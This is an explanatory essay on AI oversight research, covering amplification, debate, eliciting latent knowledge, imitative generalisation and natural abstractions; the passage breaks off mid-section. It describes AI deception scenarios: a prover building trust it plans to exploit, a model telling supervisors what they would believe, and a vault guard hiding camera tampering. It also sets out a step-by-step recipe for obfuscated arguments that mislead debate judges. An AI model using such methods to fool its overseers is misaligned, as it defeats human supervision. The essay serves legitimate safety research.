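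Other stories about Ramanujan are also less mysterious than they sound. When G. H. Hardy arrived in a taxi numbered 1729, Ramanujan told him that this is the smallest number expressible as a sum of two cubes in two different ways, but he had recorded the fact in a notebook years before. Bruce Berndt, who proved the 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan kept before he went to Cambridge, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step. On this view, brilliant mathematicians don't think in a wholly different way from other mathematicians, and a tree made of copies of first-rate mathematicians would have little trouble with Ramanujan's results.

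This seems right about Ramanujan, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. He made the connection quickly because he had spent hundreds or thousands of hours working with continued fractions, so it is a good example of knowledge gained by generalising from experience. A tree of copies has far more hours in total than Ramanujan ever had, but if each copy stops after fifteen minutes or a day, none of them builds up a feel for the subject. The tree would have to use written notes or long searches instead.

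A commenter on the post asks how much computation that replacement would take. HCH would presumably have to reverse-engineer the theorem-prover, work out why its methods succeed, and then reproduce them. This might mean untangling convoluted algorithms and developing new theory to explain them, such as a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. There is no obvious reason why the computation needed should be a constant multiple of what the prover uses. It could easily grow faster, perhaps faster than any polynomial. The Church-Turing reply applies only to running the prover, not to understanding it.

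An easier way to decide whether to trust the prover is to check how often its past statements have held up. A tree of humans can split that question into parts and answer it, and for pure mathematics this may be enough. It is not enough if the prover gives true answers to earn trust that it plans to exploit later, because its record would look just as good and the plan would be hidden inside the prover.

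### Yudkowsky's bureaucracy

The worry about short-lived copies is also central to the criticism of amplification by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI published his objections in 2018 with Christiano's replies inserted. Christiano had described to him a large system of people who each work for a single day and pass messages to one another, though none of them understands the whole task. Yudkowsky called it the Chinese Room Bureaucracy, after John Searle's story of a man who speaks only English but produces sensible replies in Chinese by following rules for shuffling slips of paper. Searle concluded that such a system can't understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can, but the man inside then has no way to make its replies reflect his own tastes, such as what he would like for dinner.

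The same would hold for the good intentions of the people in the tree, because people can steer only what they understand. If the tree as a whole has knowledge that no member understands, it might use that knowledge for good or bad ends without any member noticing.

Yudkowsky's test case was whether the people in the tree could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without calculating the full table of second derivatives. Suppose they are bright, arrive knowing arithmetic, and can get as far as algebra in their one day. No everyday metaphor explains the technique well enough to use in an engineering design, and someone who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to come up with one. Yudkowsky could see only one way for them to succeed, which was to run, by rote, the code of a more general intelligence that they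 didn't understand. John Wentworth makes a related objection in *The Plan* (2023), that the problem, not the planner, determines which ways of dividing it are any good.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning. He thought systems go wrong because of particular optimisation pressures inside them, and he planned to start with weak agents that lack these pressures, combine them without introducing new ones, and repeat. He agreed that the original problem would return if the tree searched for whatever answers its members most approved of. On whether the tree could become capable enough, he said that humans, even with only a short time each, will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face. He saw this as a disagreement about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and proposed to settle it by finding simple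 tasks on which their intuitions differed and testing them experimentally.

The strength of Yudkowsky's objection depends largely on how long each person's work session lasts. Christiano's method needs many recorded examples of human work, and there would be too few if each session lasted a month. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, so his objection is strongest against short sessions and weaker against a tree whose members have time to learn a subject. Engineers invented Hessian-free optimisation by building on each other's work, but each of them had first spent years learning mathematics.

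Yudkowsky's other main objection is to amplification's reliance on models trained to imitate humans. If the imitation were exact, the model's output would have the same properties as a human's, with nothing else hidden in it. But exact imitation is very hard, and generally harder than outperforming the person imitated. A program that played Go so much like Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master, that no scholar could tell the difference would be harder to build than one that could beat him. If the imitation is only good enough to fool a human inspector, it can contain anything the inspector can't detect.

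He illustrates the danger with a program that solves Rubik's cubes. It is easy to run the program and see that it solves them, but much harder to verify that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Christiano agreed that exact imitation was an implausible solution. He hoped instead that a smarter overseer with some insight into the weaker system's thinking would notice such side effects, and said he would largely give up on the approach if someone convinced him that such oversight was impossible.

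### Facts that nobody can check

By 2020 Christiano thought facts of this kind might be the core of the problem of supervising AI. He calls a fact *accessible* if people can check it directly, or if the simplest model that predicts checkable facts would also report this one correctly. For example, a model trained to predict the next day might also predict the next month. All other facts are inaccessible, such as what a person is thinking when we can check only what she says, or whether money is in an account when we can see only the bank statement.

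*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates Christiano's argument with a world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary observations, and it accurately forecasts the planets' positions many days ahead. They can check the forecasts by observing the planets. But they couldn't easily ask the network about mass or gravity, because they have no words for either and the training doesn't reward the network for explaining its forecasts.

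Suppose supervisors have a model that predicts what a woman called Carol will say, and they try to train it to report what it knows about whether she is happy. They can reward answers for being plausible and consistent, but not for being true. Two different policies would then score well. One translates the model's internal picture of Carol's psychology into words. The other gives whichever answer the questioner would find most believable. The second may well be simpler to learn, because a capable model can already predict what people will believe but would need new machinery to translate its picture of Carol.

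A debate about Carol would have the same problem. The opponent can claim that she is secretly miserable, but its evidence is an impression of her formed from many small observations, and the judge can't inspect that impression. Mostly for reasons like these, Christiano thought it was not very plausible that either amplification or debate could be a complete solution at every scale, though he knew of no better approach.

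Supervisors could decide to use only facts they can check. Christiano compared this to a company that makes every decision by A/B test, showing two versions to different customers and comparing an easily measured result. Such a company would let its code become unmaintainable, use up its customers' goodwill and make no progress in research, because the tests don't measure these things. He feared that people who relied on AI only for checkable facts would lose out to AI systems that used all their knowledge.

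The best-known example of this problem comes from the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano wrote with colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks fine. The system may well know that the diamond is gone, and the question is how to train it to report that rather than what a person watching the screen would believe.

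This would be comparatively easy if some part of the system's model of the vault stood for the diamond. It is hard if no part does, just as the simulated room contained atoms and no people. The system might have every fact that bears on the theft but no ready-made equivalent of the question "is the diamond still there?" A rule for translating its concepts into ours would have to hold in exactly the cases where human supervisors can't label the right answer.

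### Judging the hypothesis instead of each prediction

People who hoped to make debate and amplification work responded with *imitative generalisation*, which Christiano also called "learning the prior". As Barnes explained it to Filan, humans judge once, for all the data, which hypothesis explains it best. They then use that hypothesis instead of arguing about the data every time a learned heuristic comes up.

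Barnes's example is a model that has to name the breeds of dogs in photographs. In the training pictures, all the huskies are standing in snow. A neural network may learn that a husky is a picture with a lot of white in it, and then fail on a husky on grass. Imitative generalisation works differently:

1. Candidate hypotheses take the form of instruction books for telling breeds apart. One book has "if there is snow, answer husky", another "if the dog is grey and fluffy with pointed ears, answer husky".
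2. People who know what dogs are, but know nothing about breeds, label the training pictures by following each book. This measures how well the book fits the data.
3. The same people say how plausible each book is before seeing any data. They find it odd that a breed should depend on the weather.
4. The best book on both counts wins. People use it to label the new pictures, and a model learns to imitate those labels.

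The method searches for the hypothesis z that maximizes log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z), where xᵢ is a training question and yᵢ its known answer. This is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, except that people judge both probabilities. In the husky example, the two books fit the training data equally well, so the choice between them depends on the first term, log P(z). The final model only has to imitate people on the kind of picture it will be given, and they can check its labels at any time.

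In the translator example, z would be a dictionary and grammar of the unknown language. The supervisors would test z by how well a person using it can make sense of the text, and somebody would settle the dispute over "reluctantly" by looking the word up. Producing z would still require going through the data, but only once.

All this requires a hypothesis that people can read. A dictionary is readable because the speakers of the other language live in the same world as we do and mostly talk about the same things. For many tasks, the best hypothesis anyone can find is a neural network, whose billions of numbers are easy to improve by training but mean nothing to a reader. Barnes said the core hard problem is to find something that is as easy to optimise as a network but that a human can still engage with. She said she had no version in mind that seemed likely to work in practice.

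If the instruction book is too long for one person to read, debaters can argue about its parts, but the method then has debate's weaknesses too. It also relies on people's sense of which hypotheses are plausible. That sense works for hypotheses about dogs, but a physicist of 1850 would have given quantum mechanics a very low score, which only a great deal of data could have outweighed. Imitative generalisation therefore makes learned heuristics easier to check only as far as the shared-concepts claim holds for the concepts in which a good hypothesis is written.

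### Which argument is missing

People who say that some knowledge can't be argued for may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for these claims varies considerably.

One version of this view is that no argument exists at all. This is hard to defend for anything a model has learned from data, since the data support some argument, if only "this method was right in a million similar cases". The judge must accept that the new case is similar, but people accept that about expert advice every day. The claim is more plausible where no success could ever be observed, as with the prover that is biding its time. It may also hold where there is no definite fact to report. Perhaps nothing in Carol's head settles whether she is "really" happy, in which case the question has no answer for any method of supervision to find.

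Another claim is that every argument available to a human relies on reasons other than the model's own. This is very likely true in many cases, and often it matters no more than it does when someone guesses a theorem by instinct and proves it another way. But it matters when the supervisor is asking about the model itself. A sound argument that a plan will raise crop yields is no evidence about what else the model expects the plan to do. Likewise, showing that a program solves Rubik's cubes provides no evidence about the phone signals.

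The remaining claim is that an argument exists but requires more resources than anyone has. The translator, the reverse-engineered theorem-prover and the stock market table all fit this description. Defenders of debate have most reason to worry about this version. If understanding a model takes a fixed multiple of the resources needed to run it, as Christiano hoped, then more resources would solve the problem, but no realistic amount will be enough if the argument for each answer is as long as the training data. Nobody has measured how the resources needed grow as models become more capable, and neither the Ramanujan case nor Yudkowsky's thought experiment gives a figure.

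## The view that the obstacle is finding the false step

A long argument can mislead everyone even when a human can judge every step, if one step is false and nobody knows which. Barnes and Christiano reported in December 2020 that dishonest debaters could often build such arguments. They had no remedy, and they thought the problem might limit amplification as well as debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists a solution among the few things developers would need before they could rely on debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) still describes the problem as a major obstacle to designing debate rules that provably work.

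### Physics puzzles with human debaters

The experiments used people in place of AI systems. Two debaters who knew a good deal of physics argued before a judge who knew little. Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles, such as the one about the melting iceberg, that need careful conceptual thought but hardly any calculation. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, after at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because debate depends on honesty having a systematic advantage, and 60 per cent accuracy would not have shown one.

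The early debates were too unreliable. The debaters wrote up to 350 characters of free text a turn, and the judges, who came from Mechanical Turk (Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs), tried to finish as fast as they could. The team then used very smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task, but the debates were still unreliable.

Barnes and Christiano later recruited judges through Positly, a service that finds participants for online studies, and again got poor judgements, partly because people didn't pay attention or reasoned badly. They then gave candidates a short screening test on critical reasoning and some physics problems much easier than the ones under debate. They accepted only people who got all five reasoning questions right and at least one of the easy physics problems wrong. The physics condition kept out judges who might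 have solved the puzzles without the debate.

Many of the failures came from tricks that a change of rules could stop. To prevent evasion, the researchers made each debater state a set of claims and object to the other's. The debate then moved to one disputed claim, then to a claim supporting that one, and so on until the judge had something small to decide. Some dishonest debaters made claims that were each true but misleading together, so the researchers added a question to every round about which answer its claims supported, and let the debaters dispute that too.

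They also deducted a small part of a debater's score each time he chose where the debate went next. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can take several deductions, reach the mistake, win, and earn back the points he lost. A dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument loses points each time and finds no mistake. Barnes explained to Filan that the "magic" is that the debaters know which mistake is real, whereas the judge would have to guess.

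A dishonest debater can get around all of this by using an argument whose mistake neither debater can find. The honest debater then bears the risk of each choice about which part of the argument to pursue, and will probably end up disputing a true step.

Barnes found an early case in 2019, while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. She believed that without friction the two jets must go equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she argued from Bernoulli's principle, by which a fluid has lower pressure where it flows faster. She claimed that the pressure in the two pipes would therefore differ, so one jet would go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not identify the wrong step.

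Here the honest debater might still have won, because the point about perpetual motion is simple and persuasive. But the judge would have had to weigh two whole arguments against each other, and debate was meant to make that unnecessary. A judge who doesn't know the subject can't be relied on to weigh them well.

### A factor that neither debater can find

In an obfuscated argument, one or a few false steps lead to a conclusion that both debaters know is false. The argument is too long for a simple search to find these steps, so the honest debater can truthfully say only that any particular step has a small chance of being wrong.

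Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with the question of whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody is known to have found.

The honest debater says that it does, and supports this with a primality test, a calculation that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors. One simple test uses the fact that if n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 15, dividing 2¹⁴ (16,384) by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, which shows that 15 is not prime without using its factors, 3 and 5. The honest debater runs a similar test on RSA-2048 and gives a proof that the test is correct.

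The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no such factors. She picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. There is no prime factor below X.
2. There is no prime factor above X.

For simplicity, suppose the debate is only about the smaller of the two primes. The dishonest debater chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, this prime is equally likely to be on either side. The honest debater knows that one claim is false but doesn't know which. If he could always tell which half of a range contained the prime, he could factor RSA-2048 by narrowing the range to the prime in about a thousand choices. Instead, he has to guess. After each guess, the dishonest debater splits the remaining range again, and they almost certainly end up disputing a range that contains no factor.

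The honest debater can object that he has a proof, so there must be a mistake somewhere in her argument. But the dishonest debater can say the same about his proof, though she can't say where the mistake is. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, but so will almost every step in the dishonest one. To tell them apart, the judge would need to check a large share of the steps. If the judge could check that many, there would be no need for a debate, since both sides could write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate a human could check every line.

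Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the trick is too easy to spot. The proof that a primality test works is fairly short, so the opponent should be able to find any mistake in it, and her failure to find one is evidence that the proof is sound. But the honest debater's failure to find the factor is no evidence that there isn't one, because factoring is known to be hard. A judge who understood this difference would side with the honest debater, and the rules could ban arguments that rely on a search nobody can carry out.

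The problem is serious only when the honest debater can't make this case to the judge. A mistake in his own argument might really be hard to find, or he might not know whether it would be. He might also know that it would be easy to find, but only from long experience that he can't put into words. Barnes and Christiano point out that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

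The factoring example relies on a famous hard problem, but Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building obfuscated arguments about almost anything:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50 per cent likely to be true if your answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say.
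3. Make sure it says enough to help your case if the judge accepts it and it is in fact false.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that your answer follows from it.
5. Defend each of these two claims in the same way, and keep going.

If the opponent attacks the subclaim, it may well be true, and then he loses. If he attacks the step from the subclaim to the answer, the dishonest debater is allowed to assume the subclaim, and if it is false, she can easily derive false conclusions from it. After many rounds, she is either defending something true or has several false assumptions she can use.

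The recipe has an exact version in formal logic. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is 50 per cent likely to be true, as far as either debater knows, and claims both A and A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"). Such an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is false if A is true, and true if A is false. So exactly one of her two claims is false, and nobody can say which without knowing whether A is true.

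To defend A, she picks another 50–50 statement, B, and makes two more claims:

- B ⇒ A
- (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

If A is true, both of these are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, the first if B is true and the second if B is false. She defends A ⇒ F in the same way with a third statement, C. She now has four claims, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

Each further level doubles the number of leaf claims, but still only one is false. After k levels there are 2ᵏ leaves, which means 1,024 after ten levels and more than a million after twenty. Even if a judge could settle any leaf with certainty, checking ten of the 1,024 at random would find the false one only about 1 per cent of the time.

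The dishonest debater only has to supply one new 50–50 statement at each level of the path the debate takes, rather than write out the whole tree. The honest debater can be sure of winning only if he finds out whether A, B and the rest are true, and she chose them because neither debater could find out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the dishonest strategy takes little computation, but the honest opponent has to solve an intractable problem to win.

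The 2019 write-up describes a similar trick with counting. In the debate about the number of primes, the honest side won by always pointing to the half of the range with the wrong count. Suppose both debaters know the correct total for a huge range but can only estimate the counts for smaller parts, until the parts are small enough to count exactly. The dishonest debater claims eight primes too many and spreads the excess evenly, adding about four to her best estimate for each half, then about two for each quarter. The excess in each part soon becomes smaller than the usual error in the estimates, so the honest debater can only guess where to look. The whole argument contains about eight errors, and each guess excludes about half of those that remain. After twenty guesses, the chance that the part under dispute contains even one error is below one in 100,000.

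### Honest arguments look much the same

Barnes and Christiano built trees of dishonest claims for puzzles about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They found no easy way to locate the flaw in any tree except by looking at every claim. At each early branch, it was unclear which half contained the flaw. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such a tree for every physics question they had studied.

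A judge could still reject such arguments if they looked suspicious. They are long, and a single error anywhere ruins them, but honest arguments can be like this too. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest argument trees for comparison, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The debaters' probabilities for a leaf claim differed by at most about four percentage points, with the honest debater giving about 100 per cent and the dishonest one 96 per cent. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident in a leaf claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

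A small difference in the probability of each leaf claim can make a large difference to the probability that the whole argument is sound. Suppose the tree has 50 leaf claims, all of them must be true, and errors are independent. If each claim has a 96 per cent chance of being true, the argument has only a 13 per cent chance of being sound. At 99 per cent, it has a 61 per cent chance. The dishonest debater can therefore deny the conclusion while saying only that each step is "very likely" instead of "certain".

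The 99 per cent requirement comes from how the rules score probabilities. If the debater with the better answer simply won, the rules would reward overconfidence. When a claim's real probability was 98 per cent, a debater who gave it 99.99 per cent would, 98 times out of 100, beat one who gave the accurate figure. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored the debaters by how much evidence the outcome gave for one over the other, which heavily punishes a confident mistake. Suppose the honest debater gives a leaf claim 99.9 per cent and the dishonest one gives it 96 per cent. The honest debater gains very little if the claim is true and loses about 93 times as much if it is false. His expected score is therefore positive only if the judge thinks the claim is more than 98.9 per cent likely to be true. Few people can tell whether a statement in a subject they don't know is 98 or 99 per cent likely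 to be true.

An honest debater who reached his answer by instinct can't give his real reasons, so the objection that an obfuscated argument isn't the debater's real reason for her belief would apply to him too. A reader of the 2020 post suggested a separate debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that the honest debater's only evidence may be a feeling, after working on many physics problems, that this approach gets messy.

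The evidence that obfuscated arguments fool judges is thin, given how influential the idea has been. Barnes and Christiano gave no figures for how often it happened. Barnes told Filan that they had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can do this. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over, and judged that someone who practised could get good at it. She found some of the mechanics arguments a bit fishy, because energy usually gives a simpler solution than forces, but said she would have no such sense in quantum physics. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The formal construction proves that obfuscated arguments exist, but in 2020 it was still unknown how often a debater could use one on a question that matters without the judge noticing anything odd.

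### When the heuristics run out

Obfuscated arguments also defeat the most natural way of shortening debates about machine reasoning. In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had Alice write out her whole computation in steps a human could judge. This is unworkable if a model can answer a question quickly with learned heuristics but the version a human could judge is enormous. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* extends the theory to this case with two oracles, each of which can answer yes, no or "I don't know". H stands for human judgement, as before, and D stands for the debaters' learned heuristics. D can answer everything H can, and more. The paper also assumes that people could work out any answer D gives using H alone, but only in many more steps.

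Suppose, as before, that Alice's reasoning takes T = 1,000 steps and that each would take another 1,000 to justify to a human. In this model, each of her steps relies on an answer from D. If the debate expands only the step that Bob disputes, it takes about 2,000 steps instead of 1,000,000. With a third layer of the same size, it would take about 3,000 instead of a billion.

This saving depends on Bob being able to tell which of the 1,000 answers is wrong. If D knows the answers, Bob can compare them with Alice's. But suppose D answers "I don't know" to all 1,000 questions. Alice can still write yes or no each time, and in the worst case exactly one of her answers is wrong. If Bob picks a step at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the one with the wrong answer. To be certain of finding it, he has to go through the detailed argument behind every answer, which again takes 1,000,000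 steps.

The factoring argument shows that Alice can do this with little computation. She divides the possible values of the smaller prime into 1,000 intervals and writes "no factor here" for each. Exactly one of these claims is false, and neither debater knows which. The theorem behind doubly-efficient debate excludes this case by assuming both debaters can predict what a human would say about every step.

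### Planting a question with a known answer

In the factoring debate, Alice has to pretend that she can tell whether an interval contains a factor. Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting Bob test this directly. He multiplies two large primes that he has chosen, then asks a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate about the factors of the result. Bob knows the answer because he made the number.

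They call such a question a trapdoor. Bob must be able to produce it together with information that makes it easy for him to answer, even though D can't answer it. Alice must also be unable to tell it apart from the questions in the real debate, or she could admit ignorance on the planted questions and keep bluffing about the real ones. If the copy doesn't answer, Bob can continue the debate on the planted question, where he has the advantage. If it does, he has to go back and dispute one of Alice's original steps.

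For some problems, Bob can't plant a question. Brown-Cohen and Irving's counterexample uses a *cryptographic hash function*, a procedure that scrambles any input into a short string, where nobody knows how to work backwards from the output. Given a string x, the puzzle is to find a second string w so that hashing the two together gives a fixed output, such as all zeros. To plant this puzzle, Bob would have to start from a solution, a pair x and w that hashes to all zeros, and even one such pair is too hard to find.

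If we make a small change and let the puzzle ask for any output y, planting becomes easy. Bob can pick x and w at random, hash them together to get y, and ask Alice to find a string that gives y when hashed with x. She can't distinguish this from a puzzle in which y was chosen at random. The difficulty of planting seems to depend on whether Bob can choose the output.

Brown-Cohen and Irving also looked for a condition on the questions that would always make planting possible. One candidate was that every problem must come up about as often as its opposite. Bob could then write down any problem with any proposed solution, check whether the solution works, and ask either the problem or its opposite, depending on the result. But requiring debaters to handle both would exclude ordinary questions they can answer well. For example, a model can easily find out whether a map has a route of at most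 a given length between two towns, whereas no efficient method is known for the opposite problem, which asks for a longer route that visits no place twice.

A reader of the post raised the more basic objection that the copy of Alice could just say "I don't know". For this to count against her, Bob would need to show that the planted question is no harder than the ones in the debate. The response was that nobody on the project knew how to state such a similarity usefully, or how to make this protocol work. The researchers were already turning to a different protocol that relies on *stability*, meaning that the conclusion survives small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims.

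Readers also questioned how common the problem is. An obfuscated argument has to spread its chance of error thinly over very many leaves, which is easy with prime factors but may be hard elsewhere. For example, a debater who lied about a language that only the models know might soon contradict herself. The reply was that weaker versions of the problem probably occur often, such as when a question asks for the best plan or design and Alice gives the best one she has found. But in most of these cases Bob would find something better if he had more time or computing power, so one could give him more and see whether the verdict changes. Factoring is different because there is no partial progress between having no idea and having the factor. Debate might still work if a gap that wide always comes with special structure that Bob can exploit, but nobody has shown that it does.

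### What remains within reach of debate and amplification

The theorems showing that debate can solve problems in PSPACE and, with cross-examination, NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find a false step. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a model's clever internal representations would let it find the false step without such power, by guiding it to the right part of an argument that would be exponentially long in human terms, but they came to think this was too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time work, we can trust only answers to problems in a much smaller class called MA.

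MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power but may lie. He sends Arthur a single written proof of polynomial length, and Arthur decides whether to accept it by running a polynomial-time program that can toss coins. A problem is in MA if, whenever the answer is yes, some proof convinces Arthur with probability at least 2/3, and whenever the answer is no, Arthur rejects every proof with probability at least 2/3. Without the coin tosses, this is NP, the class that Irving and colleagues compared to rewarding a model for answers people can check. To prove that a position in limited-turn Go is won, Merlin would have to deal with every possible reply to every move, and nobody knows how to do this in a proof of polynomial length.

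A reader suggested that each debater write out a full argument at the start and let the opponent search it for mistakes. The reply was that this is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but works only for arguments short enough to write out. Doubly-efficient debate works exactly this way.

The fall to MA may be less serious in practice than it sounds, because the limit is what the debaters can check, and a model can check far more than a person can. Barnes and Christiano expect debate to verify some arguments that are too large for unaided humans to understand, but those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training. Suppose the debaters follow random paths through an argument in a million training debates. If the argument has ten levels of two-way splits, it has 1,024 leaves, and the debaters will reach a single false leaf about a thousand times.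 Training could then discourage the argument, as long as the reward for finding the false leaf outweighs the penalty for the failed attempts. With forty levels there are about a trillion leaves, and the debaters would almost certainly miss the false one in a million debates.

Debate can also verify an argument that stays correct unless it contains many mistakes. If an argument fails only when a tenth of its leaves are false, ten random checks of a failed argument will find a false leaf about 65 per cent of the time. But Barnes and Christiano believe that for many important decisions, every supporting argument is neither small nor robust enough. They think this is partly because experts' concepts can be very different from anything in an argument a layperson could follow.

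Amplification has no dishonest opponent, but it has the same problem. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. Suppose a human H wants to know whether a large number is prime. H splits the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and asks a model X whether each range contains a factor. X can't find out, but "no" is right for almost every range, so it answers no each time. H combines the answers and concludes that the number is prime, which is false if even one of those answers is wrong.

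H could have asked for a primality test instead and got the right answer. But researchers can't always tell a tree that uses a bad split from one that uses a good split without unpacking the whole tree. Training may not help much, because a model that answers "no factor here" for 1,000 ranges is wrong about only one of them. H could tell that the split was bad if X answered "I don't know", but X has to learn to give that answer on questions where a confident guess is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

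## The view that humans and machines will share concepts

In the debate about a translated adverb, the judge can't follow the model's reasons at all. Judges would face this problem constantly if capable models reasoned with concepts that people don't have. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks models mostly won't reason this way. He bases this on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he set out in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021).

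### Three claims in one hypothesis

An *abstraction*, in this sense, is a summary of one part of the world that keeps whatever helps predict things far away from that part and drops the rest. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a forum post that reviews the evidence, gives the example of a gear. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but you need only its angle of rotation to predict how the rest of the machine will move. An astronomer who wants to predict a planet's orbit can treat its star as a single point with a mass. No summary is enough for every question, though, and someone who wants to know whether the star will explode may also need its chemical composition.

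The hypothesis combines three claims:

1. The world abstracts well. For most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system.
2. Humans use these summaries. They are what people mean by ordinary words such as "tree" and "pencil".
3. Other minds converge on them. Many kinds of mind, including neural networks, learn roughly the same summaries.

If the world can be described well by summaries that leave out most of the detail, arguments can be short. A debater defending a bridge design can give the load on a beam as one number, whereas no judge could read even one step of an argument that tracked every atom in the beam. If humans use the same summaries, the judge will understand that number. If the model uses them too, it can give its own reasons instead of looking for a separate argument that suits the judge.

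Debate would get the full benefit only if all three claims were true. For example, machines might converge on good summaries that humans don't use, and then two debaters would understand each other perfectly but the judge wouldn't understand either of them.

Wentworth supports the first claim by arguing that science could not work as it does unless small summaries were often enough. For the others, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. A few examples can't distinguish between all the things a word might mean, so babies must rule out nearly all of those meanings before they hear the word. The paper also cites signs that neural networks contain recognisable human concepts and that different networks come to represent the world in similar ways.

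Shared concepts would not make a model honest. A model with our concept of happiness could still tell the supervisor whatever the supervisor would believe about Carol. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses the hope that a network might form a simple internal representation of human values, which further training could then teach it to act on. Wentworth gives this a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working, even if the representation exists. The post suggests that training on human feedback would instead favour the concept of what people *say* about their values, because it predicts the feedback better.

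### Concepts that nobody has yet

A system that surpasses humans would presumably have some concepts that are new to us. A comment under *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* compares this to people who have never encountered snow. They probably have no concept of it, but will recognise it as a thing as soon as they see it. The commenter likewise expects that an AI's unfamiliar concepts will still be "the kinds-of-concepts which a human is capable of using".

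The comment is almost certainly Wentworth's own, because it corrects a probability the post had attributed to him and then updates it in the first person. He had thought it about 70 per cent likely that the hypothesis was true and that the things humans care about were natural abstractions, and he now raised this to at least 85 per cent. He was less sure about human values themselves, mainly because they differ so much between cultures.

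He made an exception for "really huge hardware", which might let an AI use brute force to handle abstractions that can't fit in a human brain. He didn't say how huge, and the exception may well cover the systems for which people most need debate. Such an abstraction might take 100,000 pages to write down, with no shorter version, and each page might make sense only to a reader who had most of the others in mind. The judge would then learn nothing from any single page a debater showed them.

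It is unclear how much of a model's reasoning would depend on concepts that humans lack. Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, notes that people typically use about 30,000 words, while a current neural network can easily contain millions of "emergent concepts" that have no words. He asks whether these concepts would be useful elsewhere or are just incidental ways of compressing information at one place in the network. If they are incidental, the judge may lose little by not having them.

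### The bias of a coin

Wentworth and Lorell use *natural latents* to work out when two minds must share a concept. A latent variable is something a mind infers instead of observing directly, such as the bias of a bent coin.

Suppose the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and someone flips it 1,000 times and writes down the results in two halves of 500. The bias is approximately a natural latent, because it meets two conditions:

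- *Mediation*: once you know the bias, neither half tells you anything about the other. If you don't know the bias and see 352 heads in the first half, you will expect roughly 350 in the second. If you already know that it is 70 per cent, the first half doesn't change your forecast.
- *Redundancy*: you can recover the bias from either half alone. The share of heads in 500 flips of this coin will be within four percentage points of 70 per cent about 95 times in 100, so you could lose one half of the record and still know roughly how bent the coin is.

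Many variables meet only one of these conditions. The complete list of the first 500 results is a mediator, because once you have it, looking at the first half again teaches you nothing more about the second half. But you can't recover the list from the second half. You can usually tell from either half whether the coin favours heads, but this isn't a mediator. A coin that favours heads might give 260 heads in 500 flips or 480, so seeing one half would still help you predict the other.

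The bias meets the conditions only approximately. You can't recover it exactly from 500 flips, so you have to round it. The more coarsely you round, the easier it is to recover from one half of the flips, but the more one half can still help you predict the other once you know the rounded bias.

Wentworth and Lorell measure such errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the flip of a fair coin. In their example, Carol starts with no idea of a coin's bias and flips it in two batches of 1,000. After she has seen one batch, her average uncertainty about whether the other had more heads or more tails is only 0.058 bits. Most of that uncertainty comes from cases where the coin is very close to fair.

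Temperature has the same structure in a gas at equilibrium. You get almost the same temperature reading from any small region, and once you know the temperature, learning the exact positions of the molecules in one region gives you almost no information about those in a region some distance away.

### Translating between two minds

Suppose a human and a machine both observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The human explains them with a latent variable Λ and the machine with another, Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell assume two things:

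1. *Agreement on observables*: the human and the machine give the same probability to every possible combination of X₁ and X₂.
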